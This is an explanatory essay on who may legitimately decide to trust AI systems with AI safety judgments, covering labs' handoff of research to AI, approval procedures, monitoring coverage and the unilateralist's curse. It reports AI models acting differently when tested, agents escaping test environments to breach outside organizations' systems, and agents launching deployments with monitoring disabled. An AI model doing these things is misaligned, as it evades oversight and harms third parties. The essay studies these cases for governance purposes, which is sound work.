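# Who may decide to trust AI with AI safety decisions: legitimacy, review and accountability

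## What does it mean to defer safety judgment to AI, and how far has it gone?

Developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, now use those models to do much of their research. The models write code, run experiments and help test other models for dangerous behavior, including the models that will replace them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, wrote in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that it was delegating a growing share of AI development to AI systems. Taken far enough, that trend leads to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design and build more capable successors with little or no human involvement. Anthropic added that it had not reached that point and that reaching it is not inevitable.

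A narrower question arises well before then, when somebody has to decide whether a new model is safe enough to release or to put to work on the developer's own computers. If AI systems did most of the testing and wrote up the results, somebody also has to decide how far to trust their report.

### Alignment, judgment and deference

An AI system is aligned if it pursues the goals its developers intend, and "alignment" also refers to the work of making it do so. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a November study from the AI safety organization Apollo Research, reports that developers have no clear method for training models that reliably pursue the intended goals. Alignment is also hard to test. Some models recognize when they are being evaluated and change their behavior, and standard evaluations recently failed to distinguish production models from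 "Hacker-Opus", a model that researchers had deliberately misaligned.

An alignment judgment is a conclusion about whether an AI system is safe or aligned enough for a given use. Suppose a developer's current model spends a week examining its successor. It writes and runs tests, sorts the transcripts, and produces a report concluding that the successor is safe to deploy. That conclusion is an alignment judgment, while the tests and transcripts are the research behind it. An engineer can rerun the tests, but this isn't enough to confirm the judgment, which also depends on which dangers the tests left out and whether the successor behaved well only because it recognized the tests.

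An executive must now decide whether the AI system's report suffices. Deference means acting on an AI system's judgment about alignment without forming an independent human one. The executive defers if she signs because the system's earlier reports turned out well. If her staff repeat the important tests, look for gaps and reach their own view, she is using the system's work without deferring to it. Deferring can be reasonable, since people rely on the word of pharmacists and structural engineers every day, but it needs a different kind of justification from the evidence in the report.

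Releasing the successor is a go/no-go decision, which approves or refuses one consequential step such as a deployment or a large training run. A deference decision is more general and allows people to rely on an AI system's alignment judgments for a stated range of questions. Whoever ruled that the current model's reports are enough for releases of this sort made the deference decision, which applies to every later release within its range. A company can also drift into deference without a ruling, if engineers under deadline stop repeating the tests.

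### Trusting a system and letting it decide

*How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?*, from Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, uses "deference" in a much broader sense. It means having AI systems do virtually all the work of developing more capable and aligned successors, manage outside risks such as rival AI projects, and make strategic decisions. Under full deference, people use and trust the AI for everything, and they could no longer contain it if it turned out to be badly misaligned. Both the reliance and the loss of control come in degrees. A developer might defer on some tasks and keep firm control over others, and Redwood Research expects this task-by-task deference to matter well before full deference does. The executive who signs based on the model's report has deferred on a single important task.

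Trusting a system is different from letting it decide. Trusting it, in the sense used here, means putting it where it could do serious damage and counting on it not to. Letting it decide means leaving the choice to it, either openly or because the person in charge approves whatever it recommends. A bank trusts its night guard with the vault but doesn't let him decide anything about loans. A retailer may let a program choose which advertisement to show without trusting it in this sense, because no choice could do much harm. Redwood's full deference combines the two. The executive trusts the current model, since a false report would put a dangerous successor into use. Her signature doesn't show whether she has also let the model decide. That depends on whether she would have refused if her own reading of the evidence had gone against the recommendation.

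Evidence that a model is honest supports only part of a decision to defer to it. Much of the worry about AI safety concerns scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers. Redwood Research argues that deference can go badly even without scheming, because the system must also be competent and careful on messy, conceptually confusing work, where feedback is poor and people cannot easily check the answer. A model could write an honest report on its successor and still overlook a way for the successor to fail.

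Redwood Research argues that avoiding deference becomes uncompetitive and eventually infeasible as AI systems grow more capable. For a developer in a great hurry, it thinks the least bad course is probably to defer to systems only slightly more capable than the work requires. Redwood calls the risks huge and would much prefer more time. It hopes that a good enough first generation would make the next one more aligned and wiser, and so on through later generations, a situation it calls a "Basin of Good Deference". If the first generation is good enough, Redwood tentatively puts the chance that the AI systems manage the risks above 90%, with perhaps a month's lead over outside dangers. But it admits that the basin may be very hard to reach. Deciding whether the first generation is good enough is also an alignment judgment, and someone has to make it without relying on those systems.

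### The three parts of handoff

Deference is part of a wider change that Pistillo and colleagues call handoff, the gradual transfer of AI research from people to AI systems. They divide handoff into execution, review and decision-making.

Execution is the work itself, including writing research code, generating and filtering training data, and supplying the reward signal, the score that training uses to reinforce some outputs over others. Review means checking that work for harmful behavior and for the quality of the goals, plans and results. Review is handed off when AI systems check the work of AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. Decision-making covers "direction-setting", the choice of research questions and experiments, and "authorization", the approval of go/no-go decisions. Pistillo and colleagues include decisions on training runs, on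 deployments and on weakening the oversight of AI agents.

In the running example, the current model has run the tests and reviewed the results, but the executive still authorizes the release, so authorization remains human under Apollo's division. Yet if she defers to the model, the model makes the only judgment about safety. A developer could truthfully report that people approve every deployment even if those people leave the safety judgment to AI.

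Pistillo and colleagues also explain why there is pressure to remove human steps. A research process runs only as fast as its slowest stage, so each step that people still do delays everything around it. By Amdahl's law, a result from computer engineering, if AI systems did nine tenths of a process instantly and people took as long as before over the remaining tenth, the whole process would run ten times faster. Halving the human part would make it twenty times faster. Removing a human step therefore increases speed more when fewer of them remain. Anthropic has reported that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, and The Decoder, a technology news site, described human code review as the company's new bottleneck. Having a person read a safety report carefully causes the same kind of delay.

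### The position in late 2026

The most detailed public figures come from Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, posted on 17 September 2026. In August, Claude "led" 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. The term comes from a scale by the research organization Epoch AI that runs from no AI involvement to full autonomy. An AI system "leads" when it completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. One level down, it "collaborates" when it does large pieces of work under close direction. More than 90% of the work was at "collaborates" or higher, with roughly two thirds at "collaborates" itself. None of the measured work was fully autonomous.

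Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains that Anthropic built the index from internal records, including workplace messages on Slack. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, so its measure of how much AI does at the company also depends partly on AI judgment.

The share of code is higher still. By November 2026, Claude had written more than 90% of the code merged into Anthropic's codebase, up from over 80% in May and low single digits before February 2025. This figure is weak evidence about deference because it doesn't show who understood the code. Anthropic warned in February 2026 that its teams may accept code changes they do not fully understand, or rely on models for tasks that affect the integrity of evaluations. That warning is more relevant to the executive's report than any percentage of code. At OpenAI, the research organization used 5.7 workdays of agent effort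 for each workday of human labor in November. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as fast as a year earlier.

Decision-making has shifted least toward AI. Pistillo and colleagues find that people still set the higher-level research directions and make the consequential go/no-go decisions. In their summary, however, they interpret the 26% figure as showing that companies are increasingly handing off safety assessments and deployment decisions. This contradicts the findings in the body of the study, and the definition of "leads" does not support it, since a person still approves the output. A recent Anthropic project, in which AI agents designed every experiment and people contributed little beyond the direction, is better evidence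 of a shift.

Human authorization is poor proof of human judgment, because an AI may have influenced the choice. Pistillo and colleagues cite an Anthropic trial in which researchers secretly assigned an AI agent to favor one of the options a human participant was choosing between. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. Some would have chosen it anyway, so the figure overstates the agent's influence by an unknown amount.

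### How much of the work people read

Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that in August 2026 about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering at any one time on Anthropic's most-used internal platform. An automated monitor screens every action before it takes effect. Anthropic analyzed more than a billion agent decisions from that month and found that the monitor had blocked about one in 47,000. A second system reviews the transcripts afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 a week. After further automated review, the 50 or so with the highest priority reach a person each week.

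Anthropic does not publish the total number of transcripts, but Pistillo and colleagues derive it from the company's figure that one to two in every thousand are flagged. At that rate, 100,000 flags a week means 50 million to 100 million transcripts. People read 50 of them, which is between 0.00005% and 0.0001%, or one in two million to one in a million. Even among the flagged transcripts, people read only one in 2,000. OpenAI's own reporting implies that a larger share of its internal coding agents' activity is escalated for review, between 0.001% and 0.01%, though the two companies may not be counting the same thing.

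All of these inputs are self-reported, and the Anthropic estimate covers only one platform, so the total is an order-of-magnitude estimate. At 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, a billion decisions in August would be two to five per transcript, which seems few for agents that work on long tasks. Anthropic may have analyzed only part of the month's decisions, or its two monitoring systems may count in different units.

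The estimate counts only dedicated safety review and leaves out the engineers who look over the work of agents they supervise, so it doesn't mean that people see only a millionth of what the agents produce. The 50 transcripts are also not a random sample, because they are the ones the monitors ranked highest. If the ranking is good, they may include most of what matters. But if the monitors can't detect some kind of fault, reading a hundred times as many flagged transcripts would not uncover it. Pistillo and colleagues warn that monitors may share blind spots with the agents they watch. This is an example of correlated error, the tendency of two checkers to miss the same faults, which makes the second check less useful.

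Nobody has published the most important figure, the share of serious faults that both the monitors and the human reviewers miss. Apollo Research has tested monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI by planting failures in real agent transcripts. Neither company has published a comparable test of its human reviewers, and Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not extensively evaluate the summarizing and human review steps. Pistillo and colleagues want disclosure rules to close this gap. Under arrangements like these, an executive who asked for the worst incidents from the successor's trials would receive a selection that AI systems had ranked and summarized.

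### Who might decide

For now the executive can sign, because developers hold the decision. Whether the decision is rightly hers is a question of legitimacy, the right to make decisions that bind or endanger others. A developer might judge its successor model perfectly and still have no right to take the risk on behalf of people who never agreed to it. Pistillo and colleagues point out that the companies take the risks, while the consequences may fall on the public. Redwood Research wants the AI systems to stay correctable by "some group of humans" or some structure that humans ultimately run. It gives part of the US government as an example but leaves open which group it should be.

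Four groups could decide whether to trust AI with safety decisions. Developers have the staff, the data and the models. Outside reviewers could check a developer's safety claims, and Anthropic plans to give evaluators from several organizations access comparable to that of its internal risk teams. Governments can claim to act for everyone within their borders, but what they know about handoff depends largely on what companies volunteer. The public, in the countries concerned and elsewhere, would live with the consequences if the report on the successor turned out to be wrong.

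## Who makes the decision inside AI companies today?

A few senior figures make the go/no-go decisions that are still left to people. Pistillo and colleagues mention responsible scaling officers, chief scientists, chief executives and safety committees. Companies differ in what information reaches these decision-makers before they sign off and in who could stop them.

### Anthropic's procedure

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since 8 July, is the company's voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risk. Most of the procedure concerns the risk report, in which Anthropic explains why it thinks the benefits of its models justify their dangers. Company specialists assess the risks and draft the report. Colleagues then look for gaps in the evidence and weaknesses in the method, and Anthropic usually asks trusted outsiders for comments too. The chief executive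 and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, receive the draft and the comments and decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether the plans that depend on it go ahead.

The board of directors learns of the decision afterwards, as does the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. Normally neither has to approve anything. But both must approve the report if a major role in the decision to go ahead is played by "marginal risk", the argument that Anthropic's models add little to the danger that other companies' models already pose. This extra check is sensible, since a company can usually find a rival that is behaving worse. However, Anthropic doesn't specify who determines whether the argument played a major role, and it leaves judgment calls about interpreting the policy to the Responsible Scaling Officer. That officer is one of the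 two people whose approval is normally enough, and may therefore also decide whether the board and the Trust need to approve the report.

Other people can object to a decision but cannot block it. At least 200 employees receive the full risk report, and staff can report breaches of the policy anonymously. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member. The Trust can also demand an outside review, but the reviewers only comment.

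Anthropic publishes a risk report every three to six months, so many decisions about individual models fall between reports. Suppose the executive in the earlier example wants to use the successor model on the company's own computers. The Responsible Scaling Officer's duties include approving such deployments. If Anthropic determines that the model poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analyzed publicly, it must publish an analysis within 30 days of that determination. Anthropic must then discuss in its next risk report whether the deployment still looks reasonable, by which time the model may have been in use for months.

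Anthropic comes closest to addressing deference to AI in its industry-wide recommendations. They include a threshold for automated research, which a developer reaches when its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or when automation has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. Anthropic warns that at that point AI systems might do much of the analysis behind risk assessments and might be able to manipulate the evidence. It recommends very high standards of evidence and carefully examining whether much of the key evidence is suspect.

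That is good advice, but it isn't binding, and Anthropic says it cannot commit to the industry recommendations on its own. The threshold also comes late, because AI systems can write most of a safety report long before they can replace a whole research staff. Anthropic's plan for this stage includes having AI analyze the logs of its AI development for signs of trouble, which would give the people who sign more AI-produced evidence to rely on. The approval steps are the same whether people or AI systems did the analysis.

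### The end of the unconditional pause

Anthropic's executives used to have less discretion. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) describes the original 2023 policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures that kept the risks below acceptable levels. The company pledged to pause if it couldn't put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of capability. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis from the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), describes how version 3.0 substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026, removing the unconditional pledge to pause.

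Anthropic justified the change by arguing that the danger depends on what all developers do. If one paused while the others continued, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that this situation had not yet arisen, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

Anthropic replaced the pledge with conditional promises. If it has, or will soon have, a model past the automated-research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon follow, it will delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. This promise lapses once the company no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every competitor at that level can make such an argument, Anthropic will delay as needed to match their overall reduction of risk. If a competitor only has one better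 safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, the company promises to make a significant effort to adopt it, but not necessarily to delay.

Anthropic's promises don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in cases its promises don't cover, but it has not committed to do so, and the pressure to approve would be greatest in such a race. Since the change, the people who sign may also have to estimate the company's lead and the quality of its rivals' precautions, in addition to judging whether the protections are adequate. Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to make these estimates. An AI system that prepared them could affect the decision even if it wrote nothing about whether the model is safe.

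Anthropic's old pledge was never as firm as it looked, because the company could withdraw it. A narrower promise that the company would keep under pressure might be worth more.

### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI separates advice from approval. Under the April 2025 version of its Preparedness Framework, its rules for severe risks, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence about a model and recommends what to do. OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects the recommendation, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees these decisions. OpenAI announced in September 2024 that the committee could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. On paper, this is a stronger check than Anthropic's board ordinarily provides, since Anthropic's directors only have to be told about the decision.

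The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework set conditions for the general release of models that had reached certain dangerous levels of capability. Before release, the company had to prepare a written argument, called a safety case, that the risks were acceptable, and an internal governance body had to find it adequate. The framework did not make any one named officer accountable for the decision.

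Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind both gather evidence partly through automated tests. OpenAI adds assessments by experts and outside researchers, and Google DeepMind adds specialist teams who try to break the model's safeguards by hand. Developers increasingly have one AI model grade the answers of another. Anthropic has cautioned that such AI judges may overlook harmful information and favor models from their own company, which would be a problem when a model evaluates its own successor. In August 2026 Anthropic introduced a test of how well models judge proposals for AI safety research, and the model it tested agreed with experienced researchers in 60% of cases.

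OpenAI has shown that a developer can still refuse to release a model. In September 2026, Reuters relayed a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because the model did not reliably stay within its authorized scope in internal tests. Refusing a release that late goes against the company's commercial interest, so the approval step was evidently more than a formality. The refusal is weaker evidence of independent judgment, because people who reject a model for failing a test are still acting on the test result. Deference would cause harm when a report shows no problems and someone should have doubted it.

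### Formal and real authority

In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (1997), the economists Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over decisions. A minister who signs whatever the department drafts has formal authority, but the department has much of the real authority.

Their basic model has a principal, who holds the right to decide, and an agent, who studies the options and proposes one. Let E be the probability that the principal learns enough to choose for herself, and e the probability that the agent learns enough to make a proposal. If the principal is informed, she picks what she prefers. If only the agent is informed, she approves the proposal, because she expects to do better with it than without it. The agent therefore decides the outcome with probability (1 − E) × e. Suppose the executive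 studies one release in ten closely enough to form her own view, and the AI system has a recommendation 95% of the time. Although she signs every release, the system has real authority over 0.9 × 0.95, or about 86%, of them.

Whether this is bad for the principal also depends on how far the agent's interests coincide with hers, usually written α. If B is her gain from her best option, her expected gain, before the cost of informing herself, is EB + (1 − E)eαB. When α equals one, she loses nothing by approving proposals she hasn't studied. For an AI system, α is roughly what alignment is supposed to secure. An executive who approves an AI's safety report on the next model without examining it is therefore relying on the α of the AI that wrote it to certify the next model's α.

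Aghion and Tirole's model fits AI companies imperfectly. In the model, approving proposals makes sense because they are worth having on average, but one wrongly approved AI model might do damage that no later success makes up for. Their point about overload applies better. A principal with more to supervise learns less about each proposal, so E falls and the agent gains real authority without anyone granting it. This plausibly describes a company where people read perhaps one agent transcript in a million. Pistillo and colleagues cite the paper for much the same reason.

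### An experiment on who decides

Anthropic researchers tried to measure this influence directly in the trial mentioned earlier. Amaç Herdağdelen, Hailey Joren and Alex Tamkin published *Who's Aligned to Whom? How AI Agents Shape Experts' Research Judgment Calls* on 27 October 2026. The paper studies decisions that Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* describes as having more than one defensible answer. According to the fullest press account, Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților*, the researchers recruited 61 analysts experienced in causal inference, the use of data to work out what causes what. Fifty worked with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and eleven chose to work without an agent.

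The analysts had to advise a fictional farming cooperative on whether to expand its advisory program or stop it, and they made four choices of method along the way. The Insider's *Аналитики в 86% случаев принимали решение, к которому их подталкивал ИИ-агент* reports that one was whether to measure productivity by harvest per hectare or per unit of cost. For each choice, the researchers secretly flipped a coin to decide which option the AI agent would favor. The agent was to argue for that option without misrepresenting the data, and to give way if the evidence went against it.

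The 86% figure given earlier is the share of these choices in which analysts took the agent's option. The baseline is chance, not the eleven people who worked alone. Because a coin flip picked the agent's side, an analyst who ignored the agent would have agreed with it about half the time, regardless of their own preferences. If nobody chose an option just to spite the agent, 86% is what we would expect if the agent determined 72% of the choices and the analysts happened to agree with it on half of the rest.

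Analysts who had stated a preference before the agent argued its case provide a more direct comparison. They switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them and 6% of the time when it agreed. Few seem to have noticed how much they were relying on it. Mediafax reports that 77% reused the agent's arguments in at least one later explanation, sometimes nearly word for word, while 15% named the AI as the source. About half (52%) thought the final recommendation reflected their own judgment more than the agent's, and those who had followed the agent closely were about as confident as the others.

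The agent had less effect on the final recommendation. When it favored extending the program to all farms, 54% of the analysts recommended doing so, compared with 36% when it favored something else. With only about 25 analysts in each group, this gap could easily be due to chance. The researchers suggest that the recommendation depended more on the numerical results and on a threshold set for the program.

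Safety sign-off has a similar structure. A developer may decide in advance what test result would stop a release, which makes it hard to persuade the executive who applies that limit to overlook a bad result. Someone still has to choose which dangers to test for, which transcripts count as failures and how to treat a test that the model may have recognized as a test. If an AI agent influences those choices, the executive can apply the limit conscientiously to a result that the agent helped to shape.

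The experiment is weaker evidence of whether a senior reviewer would approve a dangerous model. Both options were reasonable every time, so an analyst lost little by agreeing with the agent, which may have been a sensible way to save effort. The researchers did not test whether people would reject a plainly wrong proposal. They deliberately strengthened the agent's preferences, as The Insider notes, and studied only one task, as UA.News' *Analysts chose AI’s position in 86% of cases* also reports. A safety committee has several members and more time, but it sees less of the underlying work than these analysts did.

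However, the coin flips made the agents push different analysts in different directions, so their influence partly cancelled out across the group. A real model with a settled preference would push all its users the same way.

The study also isn't evidence for doing without AI. Three of the 50 analysts who used an agent made serious errors of method, compared with six of the 11 who didn't. Those without an agent were less experienced on average, so the groups aren't comparable, but a company that banned AI from its safety analysis might well get worse analysis.

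### Decisions that stay with people

A developer could respond by declaring some decisions non-delegable, which commits it to having humans make them however capable its AI systems become. Pistillo and colleagues suggest several candidates, including the go/no-go decisions already mentioned, the choice of which version of a model to build on, and decisions to pause development or retire a model. Their list covers more than releases because an earlier mistake, such as relaxing the monitoring of agents, can compromise the evidence for every later release.

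A list by itself protects only formal authority. Pistillo and colleagues therefore propose planting flawed AI proposals among the real ones and publishing how often the people in charge override them. This would test what the Anthropic experiment did not, because the proposals would be wrong and the people reviewing them would be the ones who actually sign. The test would be hard to run at the top of a company, because chief executives approve so few large training runs that even one planted proposal a year would be a noticeable share, and people check more carefully when they suspect a test. It should work better for more frequent decisions lower down, such as changes to monitoring.

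The same authors want companies to report any case in which an AI agent made a reserved decision itself. An agent can do this without any executive deferring to it. OpenAI has disclosed that its agents launched deployments with monitoring disabled, in effect deciding to weaken oversight without any person's authorization.

Developers have so far made few promises about which decisions people will keep. Pistillo and colleagues find it unclear which decisions any developer would reserve for people however capable AI agents become. In a stock-offering document filed in November 2026, Anthropic wrote that it was considering "human review and approval of certain decisions" as agents take on more of its research, but did not say which ones. Its current policy requires the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer to approve each risk report. But the board can change that policy after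 consulting the Trust, and Anthropic issued five versions between February and July 2026. The current version would allow both officers to approve a report after reading only a summary written by Claude.

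## Why should a single company not decide alone?

Even if Anthropic closed that gap and both officers read every page of evidence before signing, four objections to leaving the decision with one company would remain. Outsiders carry much of the risk, the company profits from approval, the most optimistic developer in effect decides for all the others, and an AI system that everyone trusts could still serve the few people who control it.

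### Outsiders carry the risk

In 2026, AI agents from several developers broke into the computers of unrelated organizations. All of these incidents happened during tests, so a rule that covered only releases would not have applied.

In July, OpenAI models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July. On 21 July, OpenAI said publicly that its models were responsible, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's rogue hacking incident was a warning shot* (2026). ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, then asked OpenAI to release the details for others in the industry to study, and to provide $100 million worth of computing power for cyber defense.

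OpenAI's admission led Anthropic to check its own tests. According to the Tribune's *Anthropic reports its AI models breached production systems of three organizations*, the company began its review on 23 July, went through 141,006 test runs and found three intrusions the next day, the earliest from April. It told the affected organizations on 27 July, and the two it managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions. O'Neill and Ghaffary point out in *Anthropic AI models hacked 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* that Anthropic had not noticed them either before the review.

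Google's Gemini got into the systems of three companies in May. Irregular, the outside firm that ran both Google's and Anthropic's tests, alerted the developers in late July. Google said in a statement quoted in Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* that it made sure the three companies knew, but it gave no date. The public found out in September from a Wall Street Journal report, which Google then confirmed.

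The longest documented delay was in Australia. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a government portal for Medicare statistics on 19 June, Australian time. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* uses documents tabled in parliament to reconstruct what happened next. OpenAI had recorded the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed Services Australia, the agency responsible, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. The government was also slow, taking another nine days to inform the prime minister's office. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records.

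Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reports that OpenAI puts cases affecting third parties on a "Slow Track" for publication. Delaying publication makes sense while attackers can still exploit a weakness, but that doesn't explain why a private warning took four weeks. OpenAI said it was validating and investigating the facts, according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*.

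A developer should not decide alone on the grounds that every industry exposes strangers to some risk, or that nobody else knows enough about its models to judge them. Even an expert surgeon needs the patient's consent. A developer can also have evidence without knowing what is in it. Anthropic had the record of the April intrusion for about three months before anyone looked at it, and OpenAI found the June intrusion in a retrospective review.

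These incidents did little known damage, so they are weak evidence that a wrong decision would be catastrophic. They are much better evidence that outsiders can be exposed to a developer's mistakes for months without knowing it. The objection is right about at least this risk, which is a reason to give someone outside the company a say but not a reason to choose any particular person or group.

### The company profits from a yes

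Suppose releasing a model would earn its developer $20 billion and be worth another $20 billion to customers, but would also carry a 1% chance of a disaster costing the world $5 trillion. The expected damage is $50 billion, which exceeds the $40 billion gained, so the world would lose on average. But a company can't lose more than it has. If the developer is worth $1 trillion, its expected loss is $10 billion, and releasing the model would still earn it an expected $10 billion overall.

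Competition also makes companies reluctant to wait. Pistillo and colleagues quote developers who expect that an early advantage could compound "into a durable lead in AI itself" once models help to build their successors. A company that believes this will worry that a month of extra checking could leave it permanently behind.

A company can describe its own AI too favorably without lying, because people tend to favor the interpretation that suits them when evidence is ambiguous, and AI safety evidence often is. Anthropic described its three intrusions as closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment. Google denied that Gemini's behavior was misalignment. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Google said it had no need to announce the matter because its safety checks had worked as intended. Both companies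 may be right, since Anthropic had told Claude that it was in a simulation, and Google says Gemini stopped once it identified its targets as real companies. But each company chose how to describe its own incident, and each had the most to lose from a harsher description.

The legal structure of Anthropic and OpenAI allows their directors to give up revenue for safety but doesn't require them to. Both are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance shareholders' profits against a stated public purpose and the interests of the people the company affects. If investors demanded a release, this structure would help protect directors who refused on safety grounds. But under Delaware law only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce the balance, so residents of a country harmed by an AI system would have no such right.

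Board committees help, but they are part of the company they oversee. Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026) reports that OpenAI's review of the Hugging Face attack involved external advisors, and that OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee oversaw it. OpenAI did shelve GPT-6.1 Astra after poor results in internal tests, but a company's conflict of interest in judging its own models matters more when the results are borderline.

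Developers are most persuaded by the reply that delay hands the lead to someone less careful. Anthropic relied on a version of this argument when it dropped its unconditional pledge to pause. The argument can be sound, but only if a rival is close behind, is less careful and would not slow down in return. A developer is a poor judge of all three conditions, and when two companies each go ahead because they think the other is less careful, at least one of them must be wrong.

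Some evidence also suggests that rivals would accept a common limit. After the run of intrusions, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for an industry-wide slowdown. Hindustan Times' *Gemini hacked 3 AI companies during testing by cybersecurity firm* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman and Elon Musk endorsed the call. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies had already signed a petition asking the US government to support a way to "deliberately pace" development. President Trump rejected limits, saying he worried more about losing the American lead over China. That concern is serious for any limit that binds only American companies, but it is a much stronger reason to seek rules that also cover foreign rivals than to let each company judge its own case.

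### The most optimistic developer decides for everyone

A problem would remain even if companies had no profit motive. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) considers a group of people who care only about the common good, any of whom can take a step that affects everyone. If each acts on their own judgment, the group takes the step more often than it should.

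This happens because some people will overestimate the step's value and others will underestimate it, and it takes only one optimist to go ahead. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*, compares this to the "winner's curse" at auctions, where the winning bidder may have overpaid because everyone else thought the item was worth less.

Suppose five developers are each considering whether to rely on the same kind of AI system for safety judgments. The system is untrustworthy, but each developer studies it independently and has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that it can be trusted. If each decides alone, the chance that all five avoid the mistake is 0.9⁵, or 59%, so there is a 41% chance that at least one proceeds. If they agree to proceed only with a majority, three or more would have to make the same mistake, which has a probability of 0.9%. If they require unanimity,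 all five would have to make it, which has a probability of 0.001%.

Caution has a downside when the system is trustworthy. If each developer also has a 10% chance of wrongly rejecting a good system, the figures reverse.

| Rule for going ahead | Chance of trusting a bad system | Chance of blocking a good system |
|---|---|---|
| Any one developer may proceed | 41% | 0.001% |
| At least three of the five agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
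| All five agree | 0.001% | 41% |

Requiring a unanimous vote instead of a majority removes nearly all of the remaining danger of approving a bad system, but it blocks about two in five good ones. If good and bad systems are equally common, unanimity is better only when wrongly approving a system does more than about 47 times as much harm as wrongly rejecting one. The ratio could easily be higher than that for a system that will oversee the training of its own successors, particularly since developers can reconsider a refusal later, but it almost certainly isn't for one that sorts bug reports.

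The example assumes that developers make mistakes independently, but real developers share methods and suppliers. For example, Irregular's tests were involved in incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. If all five developers always erred together, every rule in the table would give 10% in both columns. Correlated errors make the curse milder but also make voting less useful.

The chance that at least one developer wrongly proceeds also grows with the number of developers, rising to 65% with ten instead of five. *Atria Dawn* (2026), a paper with contact addresses at Fudan University in China, presents a model that its developers built with extensive help from AI agents. They report that it scored highest on five of 16 benchmarks among the models they compared. People kept most of the final decisions in that project, but the project added another group that could choose differently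 next time.

*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a LessWrong post, argues that people who allow for their own fallibility largely escape the unilateralist's curse. A developer that knows four competent rivals have examined a system and declined to trust it should doubt its own favorable judgment. This is good advice, but it works only if the developer knows that its rivals looked and declined, and doesn't treat their caution as a chance to overtake them.

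*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* argues that history does not support the principle of conformity, which Bostrom and colleagues proposed to discourage acting alone. It reads their concession about how the principle would have fared in the past as an admission of this. The events of July offer some support for this view, because OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to find intrusions that it had missed. A rule requiring everyone's consent to disclose might have prevented that. In the Australian case, the security chief at Services Australia wanted OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without the agency's consent. A veto over warnings is more dangerous than a veto over risky deployments because it can keep others from learning of a threat. The case against acting alone is strongest for steps that expose others to risk and are hard to reverse.

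If outsiders share the decision, they also need to share the evidence. Suppose a well-informed developer has a 10% chance of wrongly trusting a system, while five outside panelists see so little evidence that each has an independent 30% chance. A majority vote of the panel would be wrong 16% of the time, so the developer alone would do better. The panel would do better than the developer only if each panelist's chance of error were below about 25%.

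Developers object that opening up the evidence would help their rivals, which is a fair objection for details of training methods or of weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet. Pistillo and colleagues propose confidential reports to government for such material, but confidentiality doesn't guarantee that outsiders will see enough. In what they call the most extensive independent assessment so far, redactions removed most of the decisive evidence from the version that readers received. Competitors would gain very little from other facts, such as how often reviewers missed planted faults or when a company warned the victims of an intrusion. The concern about rivals justifies limiting who sees some of the evidence, but it doesn't justify letting a company decide without any outside check.

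### A trusted AI could serve whoever controls it

The goals a developer intends its AI to pursue may be bad for everyone else. A company could be right that its AI is aligned with those goals and still use it to gain power over competitors, customers or governments.

In a December 2025 interview with Zershaaneh Qureshi, Forethought researcher Rose Hadshar warned of extreme concentration of power, in which a small elite gains effective control over the world's political and economic decisions. Much discussion of this risk concerns deliberate seizures of power, such as military coups with AI support, but Hadshar thinks more gradual changes matter too. Developers that hand work to AI could contribute to such a change without planning to. People can refuse an order, resign or sign a petition, as AI company employees did in July, but a chief executive who relies on obedient AI agents needs fewer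 people to cooperate.

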